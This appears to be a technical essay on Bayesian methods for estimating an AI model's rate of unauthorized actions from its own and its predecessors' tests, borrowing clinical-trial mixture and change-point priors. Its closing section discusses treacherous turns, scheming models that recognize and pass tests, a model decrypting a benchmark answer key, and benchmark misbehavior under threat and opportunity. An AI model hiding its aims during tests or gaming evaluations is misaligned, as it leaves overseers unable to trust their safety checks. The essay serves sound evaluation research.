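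With 2 unauthorized actions, the estimate of 0.8 percent is an average over very different possible rates. About 40 percent of the posterior lies below 0.2 percent, and the rest spreads up to several percent. The average is just under the developer's threshold, but the analyst isn't confident that the rate is about 0.8 percent. More runs would be much more useful here than an approval based on the average.

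A double exponential prior with the same middle half gives an estimate of only about 0.4 percent after 3 unauthorized actions. Its pull is bounded, but on this scale the bound is about three occurrences, enough to cancel nearly everything the tests found. If the new model had taken the action in 30 of 1,000 runs, losing three occurrences would lower the estimate only to about 2.7 percent. A bounded pull is therefore adequate protection when counts are large, which they seldom are for rare harmful behavior.

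The Cauchy prior can also go wrong in the way Gagnon describes. If the analyst makes it ten times narrower, the estimate after 3 unauthorized actions falls from 2.2 to about 1.5 percent. The model still fails, whereas the same mistake with the Beta prior would let it pass. If the analyst makes the Cauchy prior a hundred times narrower, the estimate is about 0.4 percent and the model passes.

The heavier tail does very little to help an exceptional model stand out if it happens to behave well during testing. Suppose the model's true propensity for unauthorized action is 1 percent, ten times the family's rate. It has a nearly three-in-four chance of taking at most one unauthorized action in 100 runs, and either prior will then give an estimate of 0.2 percent or lower. An exceptional model that hasn't yet misbehaved produces the same clean record as an ordinary one, so the shape of the tail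 can't separate the two.

### The baseball data again

Pericchi and Pérez first wrote their reanalysis of the baseball data in 2011, posted it online in 2025 and published it in a journal in July 2026. They kept the original analysis's normal errors but changed the prior for the players' true averages. Three of their seven models estimate the group's mean and spread from the data and then treat them as known. The other four are fully Bayesian and put priors on both. Three of those four use a scaled Beta2 distribution for the spread, which takes only positive values, has a heavy upper tail and here closely resembles half of a Cauchy distribution.

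| Prior for players' true averages | Treatment of the spread | Prediction for Clemente | Squared error, all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | estimated, then fixed | .290 | 100% |
| Double exponential | estimated, then fixed | .304 | 99% |
| Cauchy | estimated, then fixed | .314 | 95% |
| Normal | inverse-gamma prior on variance | .282 | 100% |
| Double exponential | scaled Beta2 prior on scale | .298 | 98% |
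| Cauchy | scaled Beta2 prior on scale | .291 | 93% |
| Cauchy | scaled Beta2 prior on squared scale | .309 | 93% |

Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season, so every prediction was too low. His record was only about two standard errors above the group average, so even a Cauchy prior pulled it toward that average. The best prediction closed less than half of the gap between the normal prior's prediction and what he actually hit.

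The authors emphasize that heavier tails also reduced the overall error, by up to 7 percent. This small gain comes from one group of 18 players and depends heavily on Clemente. With the fixed Cauchy prior, his squared error fell by about twice as much as the group's total, so the combined error for the other 17 players rose slightly. The predictions for Alvis and Robinson improved, but those for Munson and Johnstone moved further from what they went on to hit. The results are consistent with the theory, but they are weak evidence that heavy tails improve accuracy across a whole group.

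The prediction intervals have a similar problem. Clemente's later average fell inside the 80 percent interval for all three Cauchy models and outside it for the others, which Pericchi and Pérez treat as strong evidence for heavy tails. But the normal prior with a fixed spread scored slightly better on two standard measures of how well a model would predict left-out data, although the differences between models were no larger than the standard errors of the scores. Pericchi and Pérez conclude that these measures performed badly. One player's interval seems like too little evidence to choose between the priors, and an evaluator could reasonably say that the data barely distinguish among the seven models.

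The choice of prior for the spread matters about as much as the tail. The last two models in the table both use a Cauchy prior and a scaled Beta2 distribution with the same settings, but one applies the scaled Beta2 to the scale and the other to its square. That difference changes Clemente's prediction from .291 to .309. The version with the lowest overall error gives him almost the same prediction as the fixed normal prior, so an analyst who picked it for its accuracy would still pull an exceptional player nearly as far toward the average, despite using a prior described as robust.

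### Beliefs about the family and the cost of errors

An analyst may be convinced that the family's propensities follow a normal distribution and still want to avoid large errors about exceptional models. Pericchi and Pérez prove that this can lead to the same estimate as a heavy-tailed prior. The usual posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error, in which a mistake of a given size costs the same whatever the true propensity is. Suppose instead that the cost of reporting δ when the truth is θ is

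*w*(θ) × (θ − δ)²,

where the weight *w*(θ) grows as θ gets further from the family mean. The best estimate is then the posterior average of *w*(θ)θ divided by the posterior average of *w*(θ).

Let *w* be a Cauchy density divided by the normal prior. The posterior contains the normal prior as a factor, so multiplying by *w* replaces that factor with the Cauchy density. The resulting estimate is exactly the posterior mean that a Cauchy prior would give under ordinary squared error.

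A safety team can use this to justify the heavier tail without claiming that strange models are common, but the implied weights are extreme. With matched quartiles and τ equal to 1, an error about a model three units from the family mean gets roughly four times the weight of the same error about a model at the mean. At six units, it gets about 800,000 times the weight. Few developers would say that weight reflects their priorities. Someone who finds the Cauchy estimate reasonable at six units probably doubts that the family is normally distributed.

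The equivalence also holds only for the estimate. An analyst who keeps the normal prior and changes the loss function will report a higher propensity for the unusual model, but the posterior will be as narrow as before and will still give almost no probability to a propensity that high. If a decision depends on the probability that the rate exceeds 1 percent, only a change in the prior will help.

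One advantage of using a loss function is that it can be asymmetric. The proof allows any nonnegative weight, so an evaluator could raise the loss only for models that are worse than the family. A Cauchy prior, by contrast, protects an exceptionally well-behaved model's results from shrinkage as much as an exceptionally dangerous one's.

### Choosing a tail without evidence about tails

A Student-t prior is a Cauchy at 1 degree of freedom and approaches a normal as the degrees of freedom increase. Far from the center, its pull fades with distance and is proportional to the degrees of freedom plus one. Gagnon's regression paper describes 4 degrees of freedom as a good compromise between heavy tails and similarity to the normal.

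The horseshoe prior gives each case its own scale, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution, and gives the whole group a shared scale. It has heavy tails and an infinitely tall spike at zero. Bhadra and colleagues recommend it for groups in which most true values are close to zero and a few are large, because a Student-t prior on the whole group doesn't shrink the ordinary cases enough. For AI models, zero would mean no difference from the family, so the prior would suit a developer whose releases mostly behave alike but occasionally differ a great deal. The developer would need a long series of releases to know that its models fit this pattern.

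The same difficulty arises with any choice of tail. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, note that analysts may know much about a prior's location and scale but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. Five predecessors that all had rates near 1 in 1,000 fit a normal, a Student-t or a Cauchy distribution about equally well, but these distributions give very different probabilities that the sixth model will be exceptional. Under a normal prior, the probability that a model lies more than six τ from the family mean in either direction is about 1 in 500 million. It is about 1 in 480 under a double exponential with the same quartiles, and about 1 in 14 under a Cauchy with the same quartiles.

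In the running example, the Cauchy prior gives a new model about a 1 percent chance of having a rate of 3 percent or more. Whether that is too high depends on how often new training methods change behavior, and the predecessors' test results can't show that.

All of these priors also treat the unusual model as a member of the old family. Suppose the developer has changed its training method, and every later model will take unauthorized actions in about 3 percent of runs. Under a Cauchy prior, the first of these models is an extreme draw from a family still centered near 0.1 percent. If the analyst leaves the center there, the prior for the next model again puts its rate close to 0.1 percent, and the estimate rises only after that model has its own run of bad results. The analyst has allowed for one unusual model but has given no probability to the old record no longer applying.

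## How does a mixture prior allow for a break with the family?

A mixture prior assigns some probability to the possibility that the family's record doesn't apply to the new model. The analyst chooses this probability, and the test results then raise or lower it. Suppose the analyst in the running example starts with a 5 percent chance of a break. Observing 3 unauthorized actions in 100 runs raises that chance to 73 percent, and the estimated propensity becomes 2.9 percent instead of 0.13 percent.

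### How test results change the weight

Write θ for the new model's propensity. The prior is

π(θ) = (1 − *w*) × *f*(θ) + *w* × *g*(θ),

where *f* is the prior built from the family and *g* is the regime-change component, a wider prior that ignores the family. The weight *w* is the analyst's probability, before any tests, that the new model has broken with its family. Drug regulators interpret such weights in much the same way. In the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, a weight is the "probability of applicability" of a source of data. For the family's record, that probability is 1 − *w*.

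Updating *w* requires a measure of how well each part of the prior predicted the test results. That measure is the marginal likelihood, which is the marginal density *m* from the section on heavy tails, with a separate value for each part:

*m*_f = ∫ *p*(data | θ) *f*(θ) dθ and *m*_g = ∫ *p*(data | θ) *g*(θ) dθ.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the family part a total probability of (1 − *w*)*m*_f and the regime-change part a total of *w* *m*_g. Rescaling so that the two add up to one gives the updated weight:

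*w*′ = *w* *m*_g / [(1 − *w*)*m*_f + *w* *m*_g].

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

*w*′/(1 − *w*′) = *w*/(1 − *w*) × *m*_g/*m*_f.

The posterior is also a mixture. Its mean is a weighted average of the estimates that the two parts would give separately, with weights 1 − *w*′ and *w*′.

Suppose the regime-change component is the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives every count from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1 in 101. The family prior gives a count of 3 a probability of about 1 in 5,300, so the ratio of marginal likelihoods is about 53 in favor of the flat prior. If the flat component starts with a weight of 5 percent, its odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 53 raises them to about 2.8 to 1, a weight of 73 percent. The mixture then estimates the propensity at 2.9 percent, the weighted average of 3.9 percent from the flat component and 0.13 percent from the family prior.

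If the analyst instead starts with a weight of 1 percent on a break, the weight rises only to 35 percent and the estimate is 1.4 percent. That estimate averages over two possibilities. There is a 65 percent chance that the rate is close to the family's, and a 35 percent chance that the model has broken with the family, in which case the rate is probably several percent.

A heavy-tailed prior gives a similar estimate for this model, but a mixture also gives an explicit probability that the old record no longer applies, which the analyst can use when the next model arrives.

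### Why a vaguer component is harder to switch on

The flat component seems neutral because it favors no rate over any other. The next table compares it with Beta(1, 99), whose mean of 1 percent is ten times the family's rate. In both cases, *w* starts at 5 percent.

| Unauthorized actions in 100 runs | *w*′, flat component | Estimate, flat component | *w*′, Beta(1, 99) | Estimate, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
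| 0 | 0.06% | 0.10% | 2.8% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.12% | 13% | 0.22% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.39% | 58% | 0.92% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.9% | 95% | 1.9% |

A single unauthorized action is evidence for a break if the break component is Beta(1, 99), but evidence against one if the component is flat. The probability of a count of 1 is 9 percent under the family prior, 25 percent under Beta(1, 99), and only 1 percent under the flat component. The flat component puts half its probability on propensities above 50 percent, so counts such as 60 and 90 are as likely under it as counts of 1 or 3. When those high counts don't occur, the flat component loses weight, even if the model is behaving worse than its family.

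With 3 actions, the flat component would need a starting weight *w* of 25 percent to raise the probability of a break to 95 percent, while Beta(1, 99) needs only 5 percent. An analyst who uses the flat component because it is "uninformative" is therefore making a substantive choice, which lowers the probability of a break as much as reducing *w* from 25 to 5 percent would.

For measurements with normal errors, doubling the width of an already very wide component roughly halves its marginal likelihood. In the limit of infinite width, the marginal likelihood is zero, so no result could give the component any posterior weight. This explains why *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* (Hartley, Psioda and Mander, 2025) lets the vague component be as flat as desired but requires it to be proper, meaning that its total probability is finite.

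Hartley, Psioda and Mander also describe building the vague component by widening the historical prior around the same center until it carries only as much information as one patient. They apply this method to lung function, which they model as normally distributed. The same method works badly for a rare behavior. A prior with the family's mean and the weight of one run is Beta(0.001, 0.999), which puts nearly 99 percent of its probability below a rate of one in a million. After 3 unauthorized actions, *w* would rise only from 5 to 8.5 percent, and the estimate would be 0.37 percent.

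The table also shows that a higher probability of a break can come with a lower estimate. After 3 actions, the estimate is 1.9 percent with Beta(1, 99) and 2.9 percent with the flat component, because Beta(1, 99) itself pulls the result toward 1 percent. Yet the probability that the true rate exceeds the developer's 1 percent threshold is higher with Beta(1, 99), at 81 percent compared with 72 percent.

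Beta(1, 99) seems to describe a model that has broken with this family better than the flat component does. A developer would probably notice a model that took unauthorized actions in half of its runs well before formal testing, so the flat component puts too much probability on cases that would rarely reach testing. But the analyst has to choose the component before seeing the results, since someone who knows the count could pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

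### The robust meta-analytic-predictive prior

This method is best developed in clinical trials, where statisticians supplement a new trial's control group with control patients from earlier trials. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, use a hierarchical model of the earlier trials to derive a prediction for the next trial's control group. They call this prediction the meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. The "robust" version adds a weakly informative component, so that the analysis reacts faster when the new data conflict with the old.

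Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, write the robust prior for a rate as

*w*_R × Beta(1, 1) + (1 − *w*_R) × (a weighted sum of Beta distributions).

The weighted sum approximates the MAP prior, which has no simple formula. The analyst ignores the earlier trials when *w*_R is 1 and uses the full MAP prior when it is 0. This prior has the same two-part structure as the one above, but its family component is more carefully constructed. The weights update in the same way.

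The MAP approach includes uncertainty about the between-model spread in the prior, so a developer with only a few predecessors would get a wider family prior than Beta(10, 9990). Suppose it came out close to the weaker Beta(1, 999) prior. With a flat regime-change component at 5 percent, 3 unauthorized actions would then raise *w* to 44 percent instead of 73, because they are less surprising under the wider family prior. The estimate would be 1.9 percent, compared with 0.36 percent from that family prior alone. Evidence for a break therefore depends on how well the analyst has estimated the differences between predecessors, and an overconfident family prior will produce false signs of a break as well as mask real ones.

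Schmidli and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial that could draw on four earlier studies, and some AI developers have about that many predecessor models. They recommend it particularly for adaptive trials, in which investigators can change the share of patients assigned to each group if the new data conflict with the earlier studies. An AI evaluator could similarly order more runs of the new model as soon as *w*′ starts to rise.

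But the comparison with control groups makes borrowing look safer than it is for AI models. Control patients in a new trial often get the same placebo or standard treatment as patients in earlier trials, whereas a new AI model is a different system from its predecessors, more like a new drug in a familiar class. In *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, Weber, Hemmings and Koch (2018) state as a principle of drug regulation that an application rests mainly on data for the drug itself, and that data from other drugs in its class are of secondary interest.

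### Letting every model or every source break away

In the robust MAP prior, only the new group can be an exception. The exchangeable/non-exchangeable model, which statisticians use in trials of one drug across several diseases, extends that possibility to every group. For a family of AI models, with propensities on the log-odds scale, the prior for model *j* would be

θ_*j* ~ *p*_*j* × N(*M*, τ²) + (1 − *p*_*j*) × N(*m*_*j*, *v*_*j*).

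With probability *p*_*j*, the model belongs to the family, which has mean *M* and spread τ. Otherwise its propensity comes from a separate prior with its own mean and variance.

A mixture prior helps when the analyst fits all the models together. In ordinary partial pooling, one exceptional model can widen the family's spread enough to make a later model with the same rate look normal. With the mixture, the separate prior would account for most of the exceptional model's result, so *M* and τ would change much less and the later model would still look unusual. The mixture also limits how much an exceptional predecessor already in the record shifts the family estimate.

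Commensurate priors let the analyst doubt each source by a different amount. In *Bayesian sample size determination using commensurate priors to leverage preexperimental data*, Zheng, Jaki and Wason (2022) predict the new quantity from each old one with a normal distribution whose precision is unknown. The higher the precision, the closer the prediction stays to the old value and the more the analyst borrows from that source. Their prior for the precision is a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated on low values and one covering higher values. The weight on the first is the prior probability that the source and the new experiment don't match.

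Their worked example combines five expert opinions about a treatment for a rare blood-vessel disease, with assumed weights between 0.13 and 0.20. An evaluator of AI models could likewise give more weight to the latest predecessor than to one from three generations earlier.

To get simple sample-size formulas, however, Zheng, Jaki and Wason replace the resulting mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. If the noise variance is known, the posterior mean is then a fixed-weight average again, as in ordinary partial pooling. The prior is wider than before, but the weights no longer change when the new data conflict with it. An analyst who wants them to change has to keep the mixture when analyzing the results.

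### A single exception or the start of a new family

The forecast for the next model depends on why this one differs. A fault in a single training run might have made this model an exception, in which case the developer's later models would return to a rate of about 1 in 1,000. Or the developer may have changed its methods permanently, making this model the first of a new family. Statisticians call the start of a lasting change a change point.

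In a simple change-point model, every release has the same probability *h*, the hazard rate, of starting a new family. The new family's propensity is drawn from a wide prior such as Beta(1, 99), and later releases keep that propensity until the next change. With *h* at 5 percent, the calculation for the current model is the same as before, and 3 unauthorized actions in 100 runs give a 95 percent probability of a break. But the predictions for the next model are very different.

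| | If breaks are one-off exceptions | If breaks are change points |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate for the next model, before testing | 0.15% | 1.9% |
| Estimate after it takes 1 unauthorized action in 100 runs | 0.22% | 1.6% |

After the same single action, the next model's predicted propensity is well below the developer's 1 percent threshold under one explanation and above it under the other. The change-point column assumes that all members of the new family have the same propensity. If they varied, the predictions would be less certain.

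The analyst can't tell from the current model's own tests whether it is an exception or a change point, because both explanations predict its 3 unauthorized actions equally well. If the analyst divides the 5 percent prior probability evenly between them, each has a posterior probability of about 47 percent, and the predicted rate for the next model is about 1 percent. If the next model also takes 3 unauthorized actions in 100 runs, the odds of a change point over an exception rise from even to about 43 to 1.

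The developer may not need to wait that long. Its staff know whether they will use the new training method again, and that could be better evidence of a lasting change than the counts from any one model.

A change-point model also discounts old evidence automatically. The chance that five releases pass without a change is 77 percent at a hazard rate of 5 percent per release, but 33 percent at a rate of 20 percent. At the higher rate, the record of a model released long ago has much less influence on the prediction for a new one, even if nobody has ever seen a break.

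The hazard rate is hard to estimate from one family, because five predecessors provide only four chances for a break. If no break is visible, an analyst who started from a flat prior on *h* would arrive at an average hazard rate of 17 percent, with rates up to about 45 percent still plausible. The analyst could also raise the rate for a release that uses a new training method and lower it for a minor update.

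### How to choose the weight

The most common objection to mixture priors is that nobody knows what *w* should be. The FDA names the choice of weights as the main difficulty with the method. Hartley, Psioda and Mander note that although a weight in principle expresses a belief, analysts often choose it to give the trial acceptable error rates. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* gives the noninformative component a 50 percent weight in a trial for the brain disease progressive supranuclear palsy, both to reflect considerable differences between the earlier and later patients and to limit false positives. A weight chosen for both reasons is hard to interpret as anyone's probability of a break.

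One response is to calculate the weight from the new data. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* uses a "self-adaptive" mixture, in which the analyst first decides how large a difference between old and new controls would make borrowing inappropriate. A safety team may find it easier to say that a fivefold increase would matter than to name a probability. Choosing that difference is still a judgment, and if the analyst uses the same data to set the weight and then to update it, those data count twice.

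A more modest response is to check whether the decision depends on *w*. After 3 unauthorized actions, the flat component puts the estimate above the developer's 1 percent threshold if *w* starts above about 0.6 percent. With Beta(1, 99), about 0.3 percent is enough. To pass the model, the analyst would have needed to be more than 99 percent sure beforehand that no break had occurred, which a handful of predecessors can't justify. After 2 actions, *w* matters much more, because the model fails only if *w* starts above 18 percent with the flat component, or above about 6 percent with Beta(1, 99). The analyst could then choose *w* by comparing how bad it would be to wrongly pass the model or wrongly fail it.

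### False positives and moderate conflicts

Mixture priors are a form of dynamic borrowing, in which the influence of old data depends on how well they agree with the new data. Chiam, König and Posch state that such methods can't guarantee strict control of false positives. In a drug trial, a false positive means concluding that an ineffective drug works. For an AI evaluator, the corresponding error is passing a model whose true propensity is above the threshold.

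The table shows the size of the problem in the running example by giving the chances that a new model passes the 1 percent threshold after 100 runs, with a flat regime-change component and *w* at 5 percent. The second column uses a flat prior and no family record.

| True propensity | New model's data alone | Family prior alone | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 100% | over 99.9% |
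| 2% | 13% | 100% | 68% |
| 3% | 5% | 100% | 42% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 100% | 12% |

The mixture is much safer than the family prior alone, which passes each of these models almost every time. But under the mixture, a model with a true rate of 3 percent still passes eight or nine times as often as it would if the evaluator ignored the predecessors. In return, a model that behaves like its family almost never fails, whereas it would fail about one time in ten if judged on its own data alone.

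The FDA advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much an analysis borrows from old data. It reasons that borrowing already assumes the old data are relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the borrowing only by what would happen if they were wrong. That is reasonable for measuring borrowing, but less reassuring for a safety evaluator, whose main worry is that the old data are wrong.

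An analyst can at least limit the error by adjusting the weight, and *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes choosing the mixture's weights to cap the maximum false-positive rate. If Beta(1, 99) had a starting weight of 7 percent in the running example, any model with 2 or more unauthorized actions would fail, and the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 3 percent would drop from 42 to 19 percent.

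Adjusting the weight does not correct a biased choice of old data. Chiam, König and Posch describe three earlier trials with control response rates of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. Dropping the trial with the highest rate lowers the average to 0.175 and can make a new treatment look better, even if the reason for dropping it sounds sensible. A developer could introduce the same bias, deliberately or not, by deciding that a badly behaved predecessor was too old or too different to count. The family prior would then be too low and too narrow, as it can be when the record leaves out unreleased candidates.

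Simulation studies also differ on how well these methods work when the old and new data disagree only moderately. Schmidli and colleagues report that their designs have desirable properties across various scenarios. Brard, Hampson and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, are more cautious. They simulated a small trial in the bone cancer osteosarcoma, using a mixture prior for the treatment effect and a different kind of prior for the control group. The results varied with the mixture weights, the widths of both parts of the mixture and how well the old and new data agreed. When the data disagreed, borrowing could bias the estimates and reduce the trial's power to detect a real effect.

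The studies may disagree partly because they simulate conflicts of different sizes. With the flat component and *w* at 5 percent, a model whose true propensity is 0.1 percent gets an average estimate of 0.10 percent over many repetitions of the 100 runs. At a true rate of 3 percent, the average is 2.8 percent. But at 1 percent, the average is only 0.42 percent, because most sets of 100 runs contain too few unauthorized actions to give the regime-change component much weight. A study that tested only full agreement and severe conflict would miss the range in which the method does worst.

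*Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a course page from the drug company Novartis, describes "prior–data conflict" as shorthand for a continuum of tension. The middle of that continuum may matter most for AI models, since a release several times worse than its predecessors is easier to overlook than one thirty times worse.

### What the FDA's draft guidance accepts

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance covers Bayesian methods in the main analysis of trials that support a drug's effectiveness and safety. Its recommendations are nonbinding, may change, and concern medicines, but they are useful here because they describe what a regulator expects from someone who wants to rely on earlier evidence.

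The FDA's draft guidance accepts priors that borrow from earlier trials if the company gives strong reasons why those trials are relevant. As a precedent, the FDA cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that it approved in 2022. Rebyota's main trial formally included data from an earlier trial. The guidance presents mixture priors as a simple way to borrow less when the old and new data disagree. A company should specify the prior in advance, explain which sources it left out and why, simulate what happens when the prior and the new data conflict, and report the results under other reasonable priors.

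The FDA also warns that if a company used adult trials at full strength as the prior for a trial in children, the adult evidence could meet the usual standard for success by itself, and the children's results often wouldn't matter. In Weber, Hemmings and Koch's examples, priors based on earlier studies could likewise determine the conclusion whatever the new data showed. Used alone, the Beta(10, 9990) prior makes the new model's results matter almost as little.

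The draft is less specific about how to borrow. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, points out that the draft names neither the MAP prior nor the robust version, although statisticians use both widely. The pharmacoepidemiology society ISPE suggested in its comments that the FDA mention the MAP prior as an example of a mixture prior, but only the robust version adds a component that ignores the earlier trials. The draft also doesn't name the exchangeable/non-exchangeable model or give a rule for setting the weights.

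Mukherjee also asks the FDA to say explicitly that companies should check how large the errors become when a strong prior is centered on the wrong value. The effective sample size, which the FDA recommends as a measure of a prior's influence, doesn't measure these errors. The family prior in the running example has an effective sample size of 10,000 whether the new model's true rate is 0.1 percent or 3 percent.

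The draft contains no change-point model. Its list of factors that affect relevance includes the age of the data and important changes over time, and it mentions two cancer trials that use a Bayesian model to account for shifts in patients' outcomes over time. A developer following the guidance would still have to decide for itself whether a new training method had ended the old family.

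## When does past good behavior stop predicting future conduct?

Past good behavior stops predicting future conduct when a model with bad aims would have behaved just as well. Suppose the new model in the running example takes no unauthorized actions in its 100 test runs. Under the flat regime-change component, every propensity from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely after a break, so this clean record lowers the probability of a break from 5 percent to 0.06 percent. If a break would instead produce a model that recognizes tests and behaves well in all of them, the same record raises the probability to about 5.5 percent.

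### The treacherous turn and the sharp left turn

In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in an isolated environment, sees only cooperation, and releases it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own values once it is strong enough to succeed. Greater intelligence had reduced accidents by improving the machines' judgment, so the falling accident rate was not evidence about their aims.

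*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It notes that developers might easily detect and correct such goals in a system that can't hide them. A clean record is therefore good evidence about a model's goals only until the model can recognize tests and hide misaligned goals during them.

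Balesni and colleagues write the risk from scheming as a product:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

If the predecessors couldn't scheme, their good record reflects that inability and gives no evidence about whether a model that could scheme would do so. When a new model can scheme, the developer depends on it choosing not to, and nobody has observed how a model with that ability behaves.

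In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a different argument. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to fields far from its training but its good behavior does not. He expects abilities to carry over because an AI can learn the same accurate and useful ways of thinking from many different tasks, but he sees no similar force pushing its goals toward what its developers want. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for food and sex because these led to offspring, but people invented contraception once they could reason about reproduction.

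In Soares's account, a model need not hide anything before the turn, because its good behavior may be real but shallow. The predecessors' record is therefore weaker evidence under his argument than under the threshold argument. If weak models behave well regardless of what their successors will do, even thorough tests of the weak models provide little evidence about the successors.

Critics can object that no good result would ever count against such a theory. Soares replies that he is naming in advance some results he considers weak evidence, such as correct answers to moral questions. He admits that people who doubt him now may remain doubtful until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain capability levels without a sharp left turn, though he doesn't specify the levels. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*,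 a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

Both accounts rely on stories and analogies. They show that a clean record could have no predictive value, but not how often this happens, which depends on what particular models can do.

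### Recognition, concealment and opportunity

A model needs several things before a treacherous turn is possible, and it may acquire them at different times, so the idea of a single capability threshold is misleading.

Recognition is the ability to tell a test from real use. Without it, a model with bad aims must either behave well everywhere or risk acting on those aims during a test.

Concealment is the ability to keep those aims out of everything the testers examine, including the model's written reasoning. A model can recognize a test without hiding that it has done so. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an automated auditor that tried to get the model to agree with the auditor's political views, until the model replied, "I think you're testing me".

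A model has an opportunity to misbehave when misbehavior would gain it something and has a good chance of success. *Treacherous Turn*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the ability to take things by force from the ability to resist being shut down. A model that lacks one of these abilities may get more of what it wants by cooperating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises a similar concern about its own tests in *Investigating models for misalignment*, warning that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model could pass a test it hadn't recognized as one, just because the test offered it nothing worth the risk.

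*AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten advanced models in 35 scenarios, comparing versions that contained a threat to the model, an opportunity to misbehave, or both. Misbehavior was usually most common when both were present, and it rose substantially for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, opportunity alone sometimes produced as much misbehavior as the combination, or more. No two models had the same pattern, so an evaluator can't assume that a new release will respond to threats and opportunities as its predecessors did.

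A model can also start to misbehave without having planned to, because new abilities put a harmful shortcut within its reach. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy does so by being helpful, until it becomes clever enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. In a milder real case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answer key, according to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*.

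For such shortcuts, the observed rate is a product:

rate of the action = P(finds the shortcut) × P(takes it, if found).

In the running example, the earlier models might have found a usable password in only 0.2 percent of runs and used it half the time, so they used one in 0.1 percent of runs. If the new model finds a password in 6 percent of runs and is just as likely to use it, that rate rises to 3 percent. Testers could have foreseen this by recording how often the earlier models found a password as well as how often they used one.

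This route is also the easiest to handle statistically. If a test contains a shortcut, a model that isn't hiding anything takes it, and the bad results then give more weight to the possibility that the model differs from its predecessors. *AM-Bench* suggests that harmful behavior often needs little planning. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 percent of cases under full conditions but showed full reasoning about its action in only 30 percent of responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed full reasoning almost every time and hardly ever misbehaved.

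### The threshold calculation

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a family of models has bad aims. For simplicity, we assume that a model without bad aims always keeps a clean record. Below the threshold, a model with bad aims keeps one with probability 0.1, because the testers usually catch it. A clean record multiplies the odds of bad aims by P(clean record | bad aims) / P(clean record | no bad aims), the same rule that updates the odds of a break in a mixture prior.

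The odds that a model has bad aims start at 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance. A predecessor's clean record multiplies them by 0.1, which gives 1 to 90, or a 1.1 percent chance. Above the threshold, a model with bad aims keeps a clean record with probability 1. A clean record then multiplies the odds by 1, so the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests the model passes.

The predecessors' record can still lower that figure if the new model has the same aims as they did. Let *c* be the analyst's confidence in this continuity. It corresponds to 1 − *w* in a mixture prior. If the aims don't carry over, the analyst is back at 10 percent, so the pooled figure is

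*c* × 1.1% + (1 − *c*) × 10%.

| Evidence about a new model above the threshold | Chance of bad aims |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Its own clean record | 10% |
| Its own and the predecessors' clean records, *c* = 50% | 5.5% |
| Its own and the predecessors' clean records, *c* = 80% | 2.9% |
| Its own and the predecessors' clean records, *c* = 100% | 1.1% |

All the reassurance comes from the continuity assumption. The fall from 10 percent equals *c* times 8.9 percentage points, so there is no fall when *c* is zero. The new model's clean record can't support the assumption, because the model would pass every test whether or not its aims matched those of its predecessors.

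More evidence about the predecessors soon stops helping. Even if further tests reduced the 1.1 percent to almost zero, an analyst with 80 percent confidence in continuity would still estimate 2 percent. The analyst would need to be more than 90 percent confident in continuity to get below 1 percent.

A real model may be somewhere between the two extremes. If models with bad aims would pass all their tests half the time, a model's own clean record lowers the chance that it has bad aims from 10 to 5.3 percent. If they would pass 90 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 9.1 percent. A clean record can even raise the chance slightly, because well-meaning models sometimes make mistakes that testers count as misbehavior. If well-meaning models keep a clean record only 90 percent of the time and deceptive models always do, the chance of bad aims rises to 11 percent.

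### Why a different prior doesn't help

The same thing happens to the mixture prior in the running example. The probability of 0 unauthorized actions in 100 runs is about 90.5 percent under the family prior and 100 percent under a component describing a model that passes every test. The ratio of marginal likelihoods is therefore only about 1.1, so the weight on that component rises only slightly from its initial 5 percent. This small increase occurs only because a model that behaves like its family would occasionally take an unauthorized action by chance.

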